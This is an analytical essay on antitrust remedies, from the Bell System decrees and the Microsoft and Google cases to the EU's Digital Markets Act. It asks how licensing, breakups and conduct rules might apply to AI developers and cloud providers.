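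These percentages come from the 2017 version of the study. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 has the same central result, a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. The size of the effect is less certain, because an earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at only 7%. Young and small companies accounted for the increase in both drafts, so that finding is more reliable than either percentage.

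### Why the telephone industry did not benefit

Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on inventions in telephone equipment, the market the government had sued to open. A company could now build a telephone with Bell's technology at no charge, but it had hardly anyone to sell it to, because Bell's local companies controlled 85% of local telephone facilities. Those companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. In the other industries, Bell owned the technology but did not control new companies' access to customers.

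Watzinger and colleagues conclude that licensing cannot end foreclosure without a structural remedy, such as separating Western Electric from the local telephone companies. Their evidence supports a slightly different claim, that newcomers need access to customers as well as to the technology. A breakup can provide that access, but the FCC's 1975 connection standards also did so before AT&T was broken up.

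Two other factors may have contributed to the lack of improvement. The decree confined Bell to telecommunications, so Bell moved more of its research there, which may have discouraged competitors. General Electric and RCA, which were well placed to make telephone equipment, already had access to the patents.

Bell did not cut its research after the decree. AT&T spent a steady 0.5% of its operating revenue on research and development from 1949 to 1960, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 to 12,000 between 1950 and 1960. Regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investment, so it had little reason to economize. Bell could also charge reasonable royalties on any patent published after the decree.

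Bell seems to have exploited that cutoff date. From the first half of 1955, its pending applications were less likely to be published as patents than other companies' applications from the same year. Bell could still charge for any patent it delayed past January 24, 1956.

Shortly after the FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) suggested that free licensing might be an effective remedy if the main concern was innovation. Judging by the Bell results, free access to Facebook's patents would probably have helped companies outside social networking more than it would have helped Facebook's rivals, because Facebook controlled access to its users, as Bell did.

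### What Google has to share

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. He refused to order a sale of Google's Chrome browser. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed that December, instead requires Google to help its competitors in several ways:

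- **Index information.** Google must give competitors a list of the web pages in its index, with the time it first saw and last visited each one and a score for spam. It does not have to hand over the pages' contents, so a competitor still has to visit them, but it will know where to look.
- **User data.** Google must share the records of searches and clicks that it used to build two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. It must do so at least twice, and the court will set the final number.
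- **Search results and ads.** For five years, a competitor can send its users' queries to Google and show them Google's results. In the first year it can do this for at most 40% of its American queries. The limit then falls, to push the competitor to build a search engine of its own.

Google may charge only what it costs to supply one more copy of the data. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

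Google's index and user data resemble the Bell patents, since a competitor that has them can work on its own. Live search results are more like a leased telephone line, because a slow or unreliable feed would drive the competitor's users away. Mehta therefore required Google to give competitors the same speed and reliability that its other customers get. A committee of five technical experts can inspect Google's source code and interview its staff.

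### Who qualifies

To receive the data, a company must offer, or plan to offer, a general search engine, search text ads or a generative AI product in the United States. It must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete with Google. The judgment lets it use the data only to serve its own users and bars it from sharing or selling the data without permission.

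Google asked for some of these limits. In a brief, Google (2025) argued that reselling the data would defeat the purpose of the remedy and endanger users' privacy. It also wanted competitors to prove every year that they still qualified. Government lawyers called this red tape, but Mehta agreed with Google, reasoning that an audit would catch misuse of the data only after the damage was done. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble renewing their status.

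Mehta rejected Google's larger objection that AI companies should not qualify at all because the case was about search. He reasoned that Google could otherwise use its dominance in search to take over the market for chatbots. But he narrowed the government's definition of an AI product, which would have covered software with no connection to search. Under his definition, answering questions on a wide range of topics must be one of the product's main functions.

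Google has taken the objection to the appeals court. It argues that AI products "did not even exist" during the period the lawsuit covered and that AI companies do not need to "free-ride on Google's success," according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*. The argument about need is fairly strong for OpenAI, which built the most popular chatbot without Google's data, but weaker for a small company that wants its chatbot to answer questions about yesterday's news or a local business. If the court accepted the argument about timing, antitrust remedies would be hard to use in any fast-moving industry, because the market will nearly always have changed by the end of a five-year case.

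### Delays and the appeal

The judgment took effect on February 3, 2026. MacRumors reported in May that Google had not yet had to provide any data, because nobody had settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who qualifies. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Mehta was still concerned about delays in the preparations, according to Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. Google blames the enforcers, saying their proposals go beyond what the court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

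Delay reduces the time competitors have to receive data, because the judgment expires after six years. Once the government has chosen the privacy safeguards, Google has up to six months to build them. If the government chose them on January 1, 2027 and Google took the full six months, competitors would get their first user data in July 2027, about four and a half years before the judgment expires.

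AI companies may also get less than the judgment seems to give them. According to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026), the technical committee told Mehta in November that Google could share search results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answer on. If a chatbot may show Google's links but not use them to write its answers, the results will be worth much more to a search engine than to an AI company.

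Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole case. The government wants the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026), but the court chose January 2027 (Perlman). If the court upholds the monopoly finding but sides with Google on AI companies, OpenAI would lose its access while search engines such as DuckDuckGo would keep theirs.

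### The European decision

The European Commission reached a similar result through the Digital Markets Act, which requires gatekeepers that run search engines to share search data. In July 2026 the Commission adopted binding rules on how Google must do so. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* that both rival search engines and chatbots that search the web qualify for the data. Goodwin points out that this treats AI assistants as equivalent to search engines without any change to the Act.

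| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the duty | Google's illegal monopoly | Google's status as a gatekeeper |
| User data | At least two releases | Daily records |
| Price | Marginal cost | Based on cost |
| Duration | Six-year judgment | Five years of access |
| Status in late 2026 | Preparations unfinished, appeal pending | Binding rules in place |

The hardest dispute was over privacy. People type names, addresses and illnesses into search engines, and a query that only one person has typed may identify that person. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google proposed a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries. The Commission rejected it. Competitors will get only the user's region, which typically has several hundred thousand people, as location data.

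Google's concern was reasonable, but the filter would also have removed the data that competitors needed most. A small search engine sees common queries often enough to learn good answers to them, but seldom sees rare ones. American officials face the same choice, because Mehta's order also covers rare queries and leaves the government to decide on privacy safeguards.

### What an AI developer could license

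Neither the American judgment nor the European decision on search data requires Google to share its AI models. A government could go further by ordering a developer to license its models' weights (their trained parameters) or outputs, its usage data, or access to its interface.

A company with a copy of a leading model's weights could run, adapt and sell the model. It would still need chips to serve customers, so an order meant to weaken the leading developers might strengthen cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft more than start-ups. The Bell case suggests that the effect would also depend on who controls the customers. A business can replace OpenAI's model with a competitor's fairly easily, so a licensed copy could take sales from OpenAI. But Google can put its own model into Android, Gmail and search, which a competitor with the same model would still lack.

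Licensing model weights carries a much larger security risk than licensing patents did. A patent is a public document, so the Bell decree gave companies permission to use inventions they could already read about. Weights are secret, and a developer cannot take them back once they are shared. A licensee could remove the model's safeguards with further training, or lose the weights to hackers. Mehta's test for competitors, with its security standards and national security check, would reduce the risk but could not undo a leak. People who worry about a race to build dangerous AI would also object that the order would add competitors near the frontier.

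A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. The leading developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models this way, but a government could remove this barrier by making those terms unenforceable. The outputs would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. At $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000.

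Distillation would help competitors catch up more than it would help them take the lead, since a model trained on another's outputs tends to inherit its limits. It might also leave them dependent on the leader, because a company that can copy the leader's answers has less reason to pay for its own research. Mehta's limit on search results, which falls over time, was meant to solve the same problem. Distillation can also reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its refusals.

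Developers learn from usage data, which records what people ask, which answers they prefer and whether the code a model writes works. Sharing this data would be the closest equivalent to the Google remedy. But the case for sharing it is weaker than in search, because Google's lead lasted while OpenAI lost business customers to Anthropic despite having far more users to learn from.

The privacy problem would be worse for chatbots than for search. Conversations are longer than search queries and often more personal, and almost every long conversation is unique. A filter that removed anything unique would leave nearly nothing, and a weaker one could expose medical or legal problems that users discussed in detail. Letting users move their own conversation history to another assistant would avoid most of this problem and make switching easier, but it would give competitors much less training data.

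**Interface access.** A developer could be allowed to keep its model but required to sell access to anyone who wanted it, including companies that compete with its applications. This would help a coding start-up such as Windsurf more than it would help another model developer. It carries the smallest security risk of the four, because the developer can still watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer. But the developer could also sabotage its customers or charge them high prices.

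WhatsApp is an example of the price problem. According to Goodwin, Meta readmitted rival AI assistants in March 2026, but charged a fee that the European Commission provisionally considered equivalent to the earlier ban. The Commission's June order therefore requires free access until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

### The effect on investment

Bell kept up its research after the decree partly because telephone customers paid for it through regulated prices. OpenAI and Anthropic have no guaranteed return, and investors would put less money into training if they expected a government to give the result away. Bell also gave up only the patents it already had. That limit would protect AI developers less. A model loses most of its value within months, so an order covering only existing models would have to be repeated to have a lasting effect.

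Suppose a developer spends $6 billion to train a model. Before subtracting that cost, the developer earns $7.2 billion from the model in the first six months, $3.6 billion in the next six and $1.2 billion in the six after that. Suppose also that licensees compete away all these earnings as soon as they get the weights.

| When competitors get the weights | Developer's result after training costs |
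|---|---|
| Never | $6 billion profit |
| After 12 months | $4.8 billion profit |
| After 6 months | $1.2 billion profit |
| At release | $6 billion loss |

The damage would be smaller than in the example, since some customers would stay with the original developer for its support or reliability. A royalty could also make up part of the loss, but a court would have few comparable sales to use in setting it. Pricing at marginal cost, as in the Google judgment, would not work for weights because copying a file costs almost nothing. The developer would bear the whole cost of training while its competitors paid close to zero.

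Waiting 12 months would cost the developer only a fifth of its profit, but by then competitors can often download free open-weight models that do similar work.

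## What breaking up a dominant firm has achieved

The 1956 decree let Bell's local telephone companies keep buying their equipment from Western Electric, but the 1984 breakup made those companies independent. This breakup was the only time in the past hundred years that the United States broke up a monopolist under section 2 of the Sherman Act, so economists have very little evidence about such breakups. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) studies its effect on invention.

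### The Bell breakup

In its 1974 complaint, the government accused AT&T of refusing to connect competing long-distance carriers and other makers' equipment to its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. Under the settlement, AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The seven new regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

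The regional companies soon began to buy more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Over roughly the same period, the number of companies making telephone apparatus in the United States rose from 259 to 403.

Watzinger and Schnitzer counted patents to see whether this competition led to more invention. They used the Patent Office's narrow technology groups and classed a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, before the lawsuit could have changed what Bell patented. They compared these 232 groups with 6,144 others in the same wider fields. In digital transmission, for example, Bell had 28 patents on synchronizing a receiver with a transmitter but only one on cryptography, so synchronization counted as telecommunications and cryptography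 served as a comparison.

Patenting in the two sets of groups followed almost the same path from 1970 until the 1982 settlement, and then telecommunications pulled ahead. The table shows the average change from 1982 to 1990, relative to what Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate would otherwise have happened.

| What they counted | Change after the breakup | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications patents by US inventors | up 19% | 7% to 31% |
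| The same, without Bell's own patents | up 21% | 8% to 34% |
| Technical approaches in active use | up 7% | 1% to 13% |
| Patents of Bell and its successors | down 24% | 15% to 33% |
| Their most heavily cited patents | up 37% | 30% to 44% |

The 19% increase amounts to about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies that had patented before 1981 accounted for 63% of the increase, and about half came from companies already working in the same technical field. Competitors with the necessary skills apparently existed already and needed only a chance to sell. Watzinger and colleagues found that the 1956 decree increased innovation only outside telecommunications, so it had not given these competitors that chance.

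Bell's own figures are less certain because no other company was quite like it. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a weighted mix of companies (49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric) that had matched Bell's patenting until 1981. Bell's successors then filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mix. But the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that freed IBM to invent more, the comparison overstates Bell's decline.

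Bell produced fewer patents, but no fewer of its best ones, judged by how often later patents cited them. One explanation is Arrow's replacement effect, under which a monopolist avoids inventions that would compete with its own products. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret, fearing that people would call less if they might be recorded. In a shorter account of the research, Schnitzer and Watzinger add that Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies.

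### What the patent figures leave out

The rise in patents probably reflects a real increase in invention, not just a greater tendency to patent. Software patents became available in the United States in 1981, and the country created a specialized patent appeals court in 1982, which may have encouraged companies to patent more. But the comparison groups faced the same patent law, and the increase is still 16% without software and data patents. Telecommunications companies outside the Bell System also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983.

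The size of the national gain is harder to judge. If engineers left neighboring fields to work on telephones, patents would fall in the comparison groups as they rose in telecommunications, and the method would count the same move twice. The 19% also reflects the effect of the whole settlement, including the equal-access duty and the ban on manufacturing, so it does not show what separate ownership would have done alone. Foreign companies gained from the open market too. The United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988.

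The patent data end in 1990, when Bell Labs still looked healthy. AT&T's research budget had grown from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and scientists later won four Nobel Prizes for work done there between 1982 and 1990. But in 1996 AT&T moved most of the laboratory into a new equipment company, Lucent, which shrank drastically after the technology boom ended, and Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia. The breakup probably contributed to the decline, because competition kept AT&T from charging telephone customers for basic research. AT&T's decision to create Lucent and the collapse in telecommunications spending after 2000 also contributed. It is impossible to know how many more discoveries Bell Labs might have made if AT&T had been protected from competition.

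### Standard Oil

Watzinger and Schnitzer looked for the same effect after the Supreme Court in 1911 upheld the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies. Standard Oil had used its pipelines and its contracts with railroads to keep competing refiners from moving their oil, much as Bell used its local lines. After the breakup, patenting in oil-related technologies rose 14.9% more than in similar fields (95% interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

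This result is weaker evidence than the Bell study. Patent records from before 1910 mostly omit the owner's name, so Watzinger and Schnitzer could not identify Standard Oil's own patents. They counted a field as oil-related if at least one of its patents from 1931 to 1940 had "oil" in the title or owner's name. That method tends to select fields where oil inventions had flourished, whatever the reason. Car ownership also grew greatly in the 1910s, which would have encouraged research on gasoline even without the breakup. Still, the two increases are similar in size, and each began soon after the breakup.

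### The test from the Microsoft case

American judges do not choose between antitrust remedies by comparing their likely effects on innovation. In 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its applications. An appeals court overturned that order in 2001 and required stronger proof to break up a monopolist than to find it liable.

To find Microsoft liable, the court needed only to infer that the company's conduct could have contributed significantly to its monopoly. Nobody can reconstruct how a market would have developed without the illegal conduct, and the court reasoned that requiring plaintiffs to do so would encourage monopolists to act earlier, while their rivals were still small. But a breakup requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly.

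Suppose a company that broke antitrust law has 90% of a market. If it would have had 80% through better products alone, a breakup would mostly take away what it had earned, and banning the illegal conduct would be enough. If it would have had only 40%, most of its position came from breaking the law, and a breakup would be easier to justify.

The appeals court also doubted that anyone could easily divide a company that had grown without mergers. It cited a 1953 case in which a judge refused to split United Shoe Machinery into three because the company made all its machines in one plant. In 1968, though, the Supreme Court told the trial court to consider stronger measures against United Shoe, because a decade of milder ones had failed to restore competition.

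### Chrome

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome because Google's search engine is the default in that browser, through which Americans make about 20% of their searches. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale and explained why in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

Google argued that, under the Microsoft case, the government had to prove that Google would have lost its monopoly without the illegal contracts. Mehta rejected this reading. He thought more severe remedies should require more evidence, with a ban on the illegal conduct requiring the least and a forced sale the most.

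Even so, after two trials, Mehta could not find that Google's illegal conduct was responsible for enough of its dominance to justify a sale. The contracts had helped preserve the monopoly, but so had the quality of Google's search engine, its investment and its brand. Mehta accepted that the contracts might have contributed to some of those advantages by bringing Google more users and data.

Mehta also thought that a sale of Chrome was a poor fit for the offense. The government had never claimed that Google broke the law by making its search engine the default in Chrome. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the case covered only the US market. Chrome also depends on Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could recreate them without making the browser worse. The benefit also looked modest. The government's own economist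 estimated that a sale would move 7% of the search market from Google to its competitors.

The causation test is hard for the government to meet when a monopolist's illegal conduct has lasted a long time. After a decade of exclusive contracts, nobody can separate the advantages a firm gained legally from those it gained illegally. That uncertainty counted against Google at the liability stage but in its favor when the government asked for a breakup.

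### The ad exchange

The government had a better chance of winning a breakup in a second case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two kinds of software that website publishers use to sell advertising space, and had illegally tied them together. One is the ad server, which chooses the ad that fills a space, and the other is the ad exchange, where buyers bid for the space. Google had entered this business by buying the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008, so the objection to breaking up companies that grew without mergers was weaker.

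The Justice Department asked Brinkema to order a sale of the exchange within a year. It also wanted Google to publish the code that picks the winning ad, and to sell the rest of the ad server if competition did not recover. The department warned in its brief that conduct rules would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats" supervising a company with every reason to resist.

Brinkema rejected all three proposals on September 2, 2026, and ordered detailed conduct rules instead. According to The National Law Review, she admitted that the case for a breakup was "arguably closer" than in the search case, because Google had illegally acquired its monopolies as well as maintained them. But lawful factors had also contributed a lot to those monopolies, including investment and the advertisers that Google's search business brought in. She also noted that no court had ever broken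 up a company for tying together integrated technology products.

Practical problems also counted against the sale. The exchange runs on infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and migrations of comparable size have taken five to eight years. Google could carry out the conduct rules, by contrast, within 15 months. The government also had not found a buyer.

The missing buyer is the least convincing of these reasons. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, points out that interested companies had testified but, like any buyer, could not commit before examining the business. Google had also modeled closing the exchange and publishing the auction code, according to internal documents reported in PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). But that modeling does not show that another company could run the exchange,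 and the estimate of five to eight years is a strong objection in a fast-changing market.

Both judges also treated AI as a reason for restraint. Mehta expected AI products to challenge Google's search business, and Montoya reports that Brinkema thought AI could threaten advertising on ordinary websites. An AI developer facing a breakup could similarly argue that the next generation of models may threaten its business.

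American enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. In the Google ad tech case, Google and the Justice Department filed competing drafts of the final judgment in October (AdExchanger, *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*). Google plans to appeal its loss (Perlman, 2026, *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*), and the Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup.

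### The European Commission's view

In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own services in the same advertising business. The Commission took the preliminary view that Google's conflicts of interest would end only if it sold some of those services. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts that view with Brinkema's ruling.

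The Commission and Brinkema disagree mainly about how far to trust Google. PPC Land reports that the Commission expected conduct rules to fail because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Brinkema heard similar evidence, but she held that courts presume companies will obey their orders and that Google would face contempt sanctions if it did not. AT&T's history supports the Commission's skepticism, since the company replaced its illegal ban on outside equipment with a requirement to use an expensive protective device that customers did not need.

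But the Commission has not ordered a sale either. Google offered changes to its products in November 2025, and the Commission asked companies in the market to comment on them. Google has also asked an EU court to annul the decision. By September 2026, a year after the fine, the Commission's view was still preliminary.

### What governments could divide in AI

Courts have found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, but no court has found one in AI models or computing. Judges have therefore not yet had to decide whether the Microsoft test would justify breaking up an AI business. Congress or the EU could require separation by law without meeting that test, but they would still need to know whether separation would work.

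Schnitzer and Watzinger suggest two conditions for repeating the Bell result. The company must control something that competitors need, and capable competitors must be ready to enter once they can get it. AI clearly meets the second condition. The first is doubtful for models, because customers can choose among several good ones, but more plausible for computing power when chips are scarce.

**Cloud from models.** Separating cloud from models would most resemble the Bell breakup, because the cloud company controls an input that several model developers need. Google has to divide its chips between Gemini and paying customers such as Anthropic, and a separate cloud company would have no reason to prefer Gemini. But AT&T's local companies were already separate subsidiaries with their own networks and customers, while Google's models run on chips and data centers that it also uses for its other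 products. Mehta was worried about Chrome's dependence on the rest of Google, and the models' dependence would be at least as great.

**Separating models from applications.** Making a developer such as OpenAI give up its applications could raise prices. Suppose an assistant costs $4 a month per customer to run, 20 million people would use it if it were free, and each dollar added to the monthly price reduces that number by a million. A monopolist that controlled both the model and the assistant would earn the most by charging $12 a month.

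| Competition after the split | Price of the model | Price customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| None in either business | $12 | $16 |
| Among assistants only | $12 | $12 |
| Among both models and assistants | $4 | $4 |

Without competition, customers pay $16 after the split because each company adds its own markup. Competition among assistants removes one markup, which only returns the price to its level before the split. Competition among models saves customers much more and doesn't require a split. The example ignores innovation, where the Bell breakup helped most, so a split could still be worthwhile if developers were keeping better applications out of the market.

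Microsoft could sell its shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google could sell theirs in Anthropic, without dividing data centers or moving code. The justification for such sales is that a company competes less hard against a rival it partly owns. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. If its Copilot assistant takes a customer from ChatGPT who is worth $100 in profit to either company, Microsoft gains $100 but loses about $27 through its stake.

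### Why merger reviews did not reach the stakes

Competition authorities have already examined many of these relationships. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law.

| Authority | Deals it found outside merger law | Other outcomes |
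|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Microsoft–OpenAI, Microsoft–Mistral, Amazon–Anthropic | Approved Microsoft–Inflection after review |
| Germany | Microsoft–OpenAI | – |
| Brazil | Nvidia–Run:ai, Microsoft–Mistral, Google–Character.AI | Ordered a review of Microsoft–Inflection |
| European Union | – | Closed its procedure on Microsoft–Inflection |

Merger law generally applies when one company gains control over another's decisions. A minority stake combined with a supply contract can give a cloud company considerable influence without control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, supply of computing and license to OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI had recently found new investors, arranged bank credit and won the right to use other data centers, so the authority concluded that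 Microsoft did not control it.

Vaithyanathan objects that companies can design deals to stay just short of control, and that several such deals can concentrate an industry even if each is harmless on its own. One way around the problem is to give regulators more discretion, as in Brazil, where the competition authority can examine deals below the usual revenue thresholds and decided that Microsoft–Inflection was in substance an acquisition. A broader test would also catch ordinary investments, as Vaithyanathan acknowledges, and new developers need investors. OpenAI's growing independence also counts against the idea that partial stakes inevitably lead to control.

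Section 7 of the Clayton Act offers a more direct route in American law, because it covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock that may substantially reduce competition. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1961 the Supreme Court required du Pont to sell the shares, calling a sale the natural remedy for an illegal stock purchase. When the Justice Department cited this precedent in the search case, Mehta replied that the case did not involve section 7 or a monopoly built through acquisitions. A suit over Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could rely on section 7.

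The law exempts shares that a company buys solely as an investment, so Microsoft's purpose would matter. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, cites a message from Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Scott's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon's cloud and make its next big advance there. This suggests Microsoft wanted to keep an important customer as well as earn a return. The government would still have to show that the stake was likely to reduce competition, and OpenAI's freedom to buy computing elsewhere would be good evidence for Microsoft.

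In the Google search case, the Justice Department first wanted the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped that demand in March 2025. It asked instead for 30 days' notice of new investments in competitors and AI companies, including those below the $126.4 million threshold at which companies normally had to report a deal. Judge Mehta refused the notice requirement because the case had not involved any illegal acquisition.

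Selling the stakes would also do little to reduce the developers' dependence on the cloud companies. Anthropic would still owe Amazon more than $100 billion for chips and cloud services over the decade. Amazon would have less reason to favor Anthropic over other customers, but it would still decide how much computing power Anthropic got beyond what the contract guaranteed.

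## What conduct rules have achieved

A regulator could let Amazon keep its stake in Anthropic but order it to divide scarce chips among its customers by a published formula, regardless of who owns shares in them. This would be a conduct remedy, the kind American judges chose for Microsoft in 2002 and for Google's advertising business in 2026. Competition authorities in several countries have also used conduct remedies against Meta and Google over AI assistants.

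### What a conduct order needs

A workable order contains a specific rule, for example that Amazon must supply chips equally quickly to customers who pay the same price. If a court merely told Amazon to treat its customers fairly, Amazon would not know what to change, and nobody could prove that it had disobeyed. The order also sets a measurable standard, such as average waiting times within 5% of each other every month, and gives a monitor the information to check it, in this case a record of every request and when Amazon met it. It includes a penalty, and it has an end date because a rule written for one technology can become useless or harmful when the next one arrives.

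The penalty has to account for the chance that the violation goes undetected. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million a month by favoring one customer, expects to do so for two years, and thinks it has a one in four chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $960 million to make this unprofitable. Bell Atlantic paid $13 million in total after it left its competitors' orders unfilled in New York.

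A clear rule is not enough if the regulator relies on the company to report whether it is complying. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show Windows users in Europe a screen for choosing a browser. The screen was missing from one version of Windows from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million people never saw it. Yet in December 2011 Microsoft told the Commission that it was complying. It later blamed a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. A monitor who bought a few new computers in Europe each month would have quickly found the problem.

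### How a high price can defeat an access rule

An order that makes a company serve its competitors achieves little if the company can set any price it likes. Suppose a developer charges other companies $10 a month per user for its model and sells its own application, built on the same model, for $12. Running an application costs $4 a month per user on top of the model, and the developer spends $3 a month on computing to serve each user.

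| Monthly figures per user | Rival's application | Developer's own application |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the user | $12 | $12 |
| Cost of the model | $10 | $3 |
| Other running costs | $4 | $4 |
| Profit | –$2 | $5 |

The rival runs its application just as efficiently as the developer and still loses $2 on every user. Economists call this a price squeeze or margin squeeze. The developer never refuses to sell to the rival, so it obeys any rule that only requires access.

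The squeeze also costs the developer money at first, because it earns $7 on each user the rival serves ($10 minus $3) but only $5 on each of its own. It might accept the loss if it expected to raise its price to $16 and earn $9 per user once the rival closed, or if the rival was about to move its users to another developer's model.

A regulator can detect a squeeze by checking whether the developer's application would make a profit if it paid the price that rivals pay. Here it would lose $2. The developer could pass the test by cutting the price of its model to $8, which would help customers, or by raising the price of its application to $14, which would hurt them. The US Supreme Court was concerned about the second possibility in 2009, when it rejected the internet providers' complaint about AT&T's prices. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, has treated a squeeze by a dominant company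 as an abuse in itself since 2010.

Microsoft's dealings with the European Commission show how long a dispute over price can last. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give makers of competing server software the information they needed to work with Windows. Microsoft at first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's revenue from the product, plus 3.87% if the licensee also wanted Microsoft's patents. In October 2007 it reduced the price of the information to a single payment of €10,000. By then, competitors had gone three and a half years without the information on terms that the Commission considered reasonable. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the earlier prices, and an EU court later cut the fine to €860 million.

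### The 2002 Microsoft judgment

Microsoft settled its American case with the Justice Department in November 2001, a few months after the appeals court overturned the order to break it up. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the final judgment a year later. It aimed to protect "middleware", programs such as browsers that other software can run on. The main rules were:

- Microsoft could not punish computer makers for installing or promoting competing software.
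- It had to license Windows to the 20 largest computer makers on uniform, published terms.
- Computer makers and users could hide the icons for Microsoft's own middleware, including Internet Explorer.
- Microsoft had to publish the parts of Windows that its middleware relied on, so that competitors' programs could use them too.
- It had to license the protocols (the technical rules for exchanging data) that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers.

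Some of the standards were specific. For a new version of Windows, for example, Microsoft had to publish the information by the time it offered a test version to its subscribing developers or distributed 150,000 test copies.

Microsoft paid for a technical committee of three experts to monitor it. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee could read the Windows source code and interview employees. But the judgment barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court and barred committee members from testifying. If Microsoft had refused to fix a problem, government lawyers would have had to prove the violation from other evidence.

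The judgment was supposed to last five years, but it expired in May 2011, eight and a half years after it began. Most of the delay came from the protocol licenses, which were useful only if Microsoft documented the protocols accurately. By 2006 testers had found so many errors that Microsoft started rewriting the documents and agreed to extend that part of the judgment by two years. In January 2008, at the request of several states, Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other rules to match because the documents were still unfinished. The judgment was extended again in 2009.

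People still disagree about whether the Microsoft judgment worked. The Justice Department considered it a success and pointed to new competition in browsers. Computer makers also became bolder. In 2006 Dell agreed to install Google's software on its new computers, a kind of deal Microsoft had discouraged with Netscape. Critics reply that Windows still ran about nine in ten personal computers when the judgment ended. Internet Explorer kept its lead for most of that period, and its serious competitors, Firefox and Chrome, spread largely through downloads that Microsoft could hardly have prevented. The biggest threat to Windows came from smartphones, which the judgment did not address.

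Nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done to Firefox or Google without the judgment, so neither side can settle the argument. The individual rules are easier to compare. The ban on retaliation worked fairly well, probably because it only required Microsoft to stop doing something, and a computer maker would know if Microsoft broke it. The protocol rule required Microsoft to produce something new that was good enough for competitors to use, and Microsoft still had not done so after more than five years.

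### The rules for Google's advertising business

Brinkema's September 2026 order depends heavily on the harder kind of rule. For years, Google's ad server let Google's ad exchange see competitors' best price before it bid. From 2019, Google also stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for its exchange than for others. In 2025, Google offered to drop these minimum-price rules and let other companies' ad servers receive its exchange's bids in real time. The government wanted similar conduct rules as well as a sale, and Brinkema wrote that the two sides' conduct proposals essentially overlapped.

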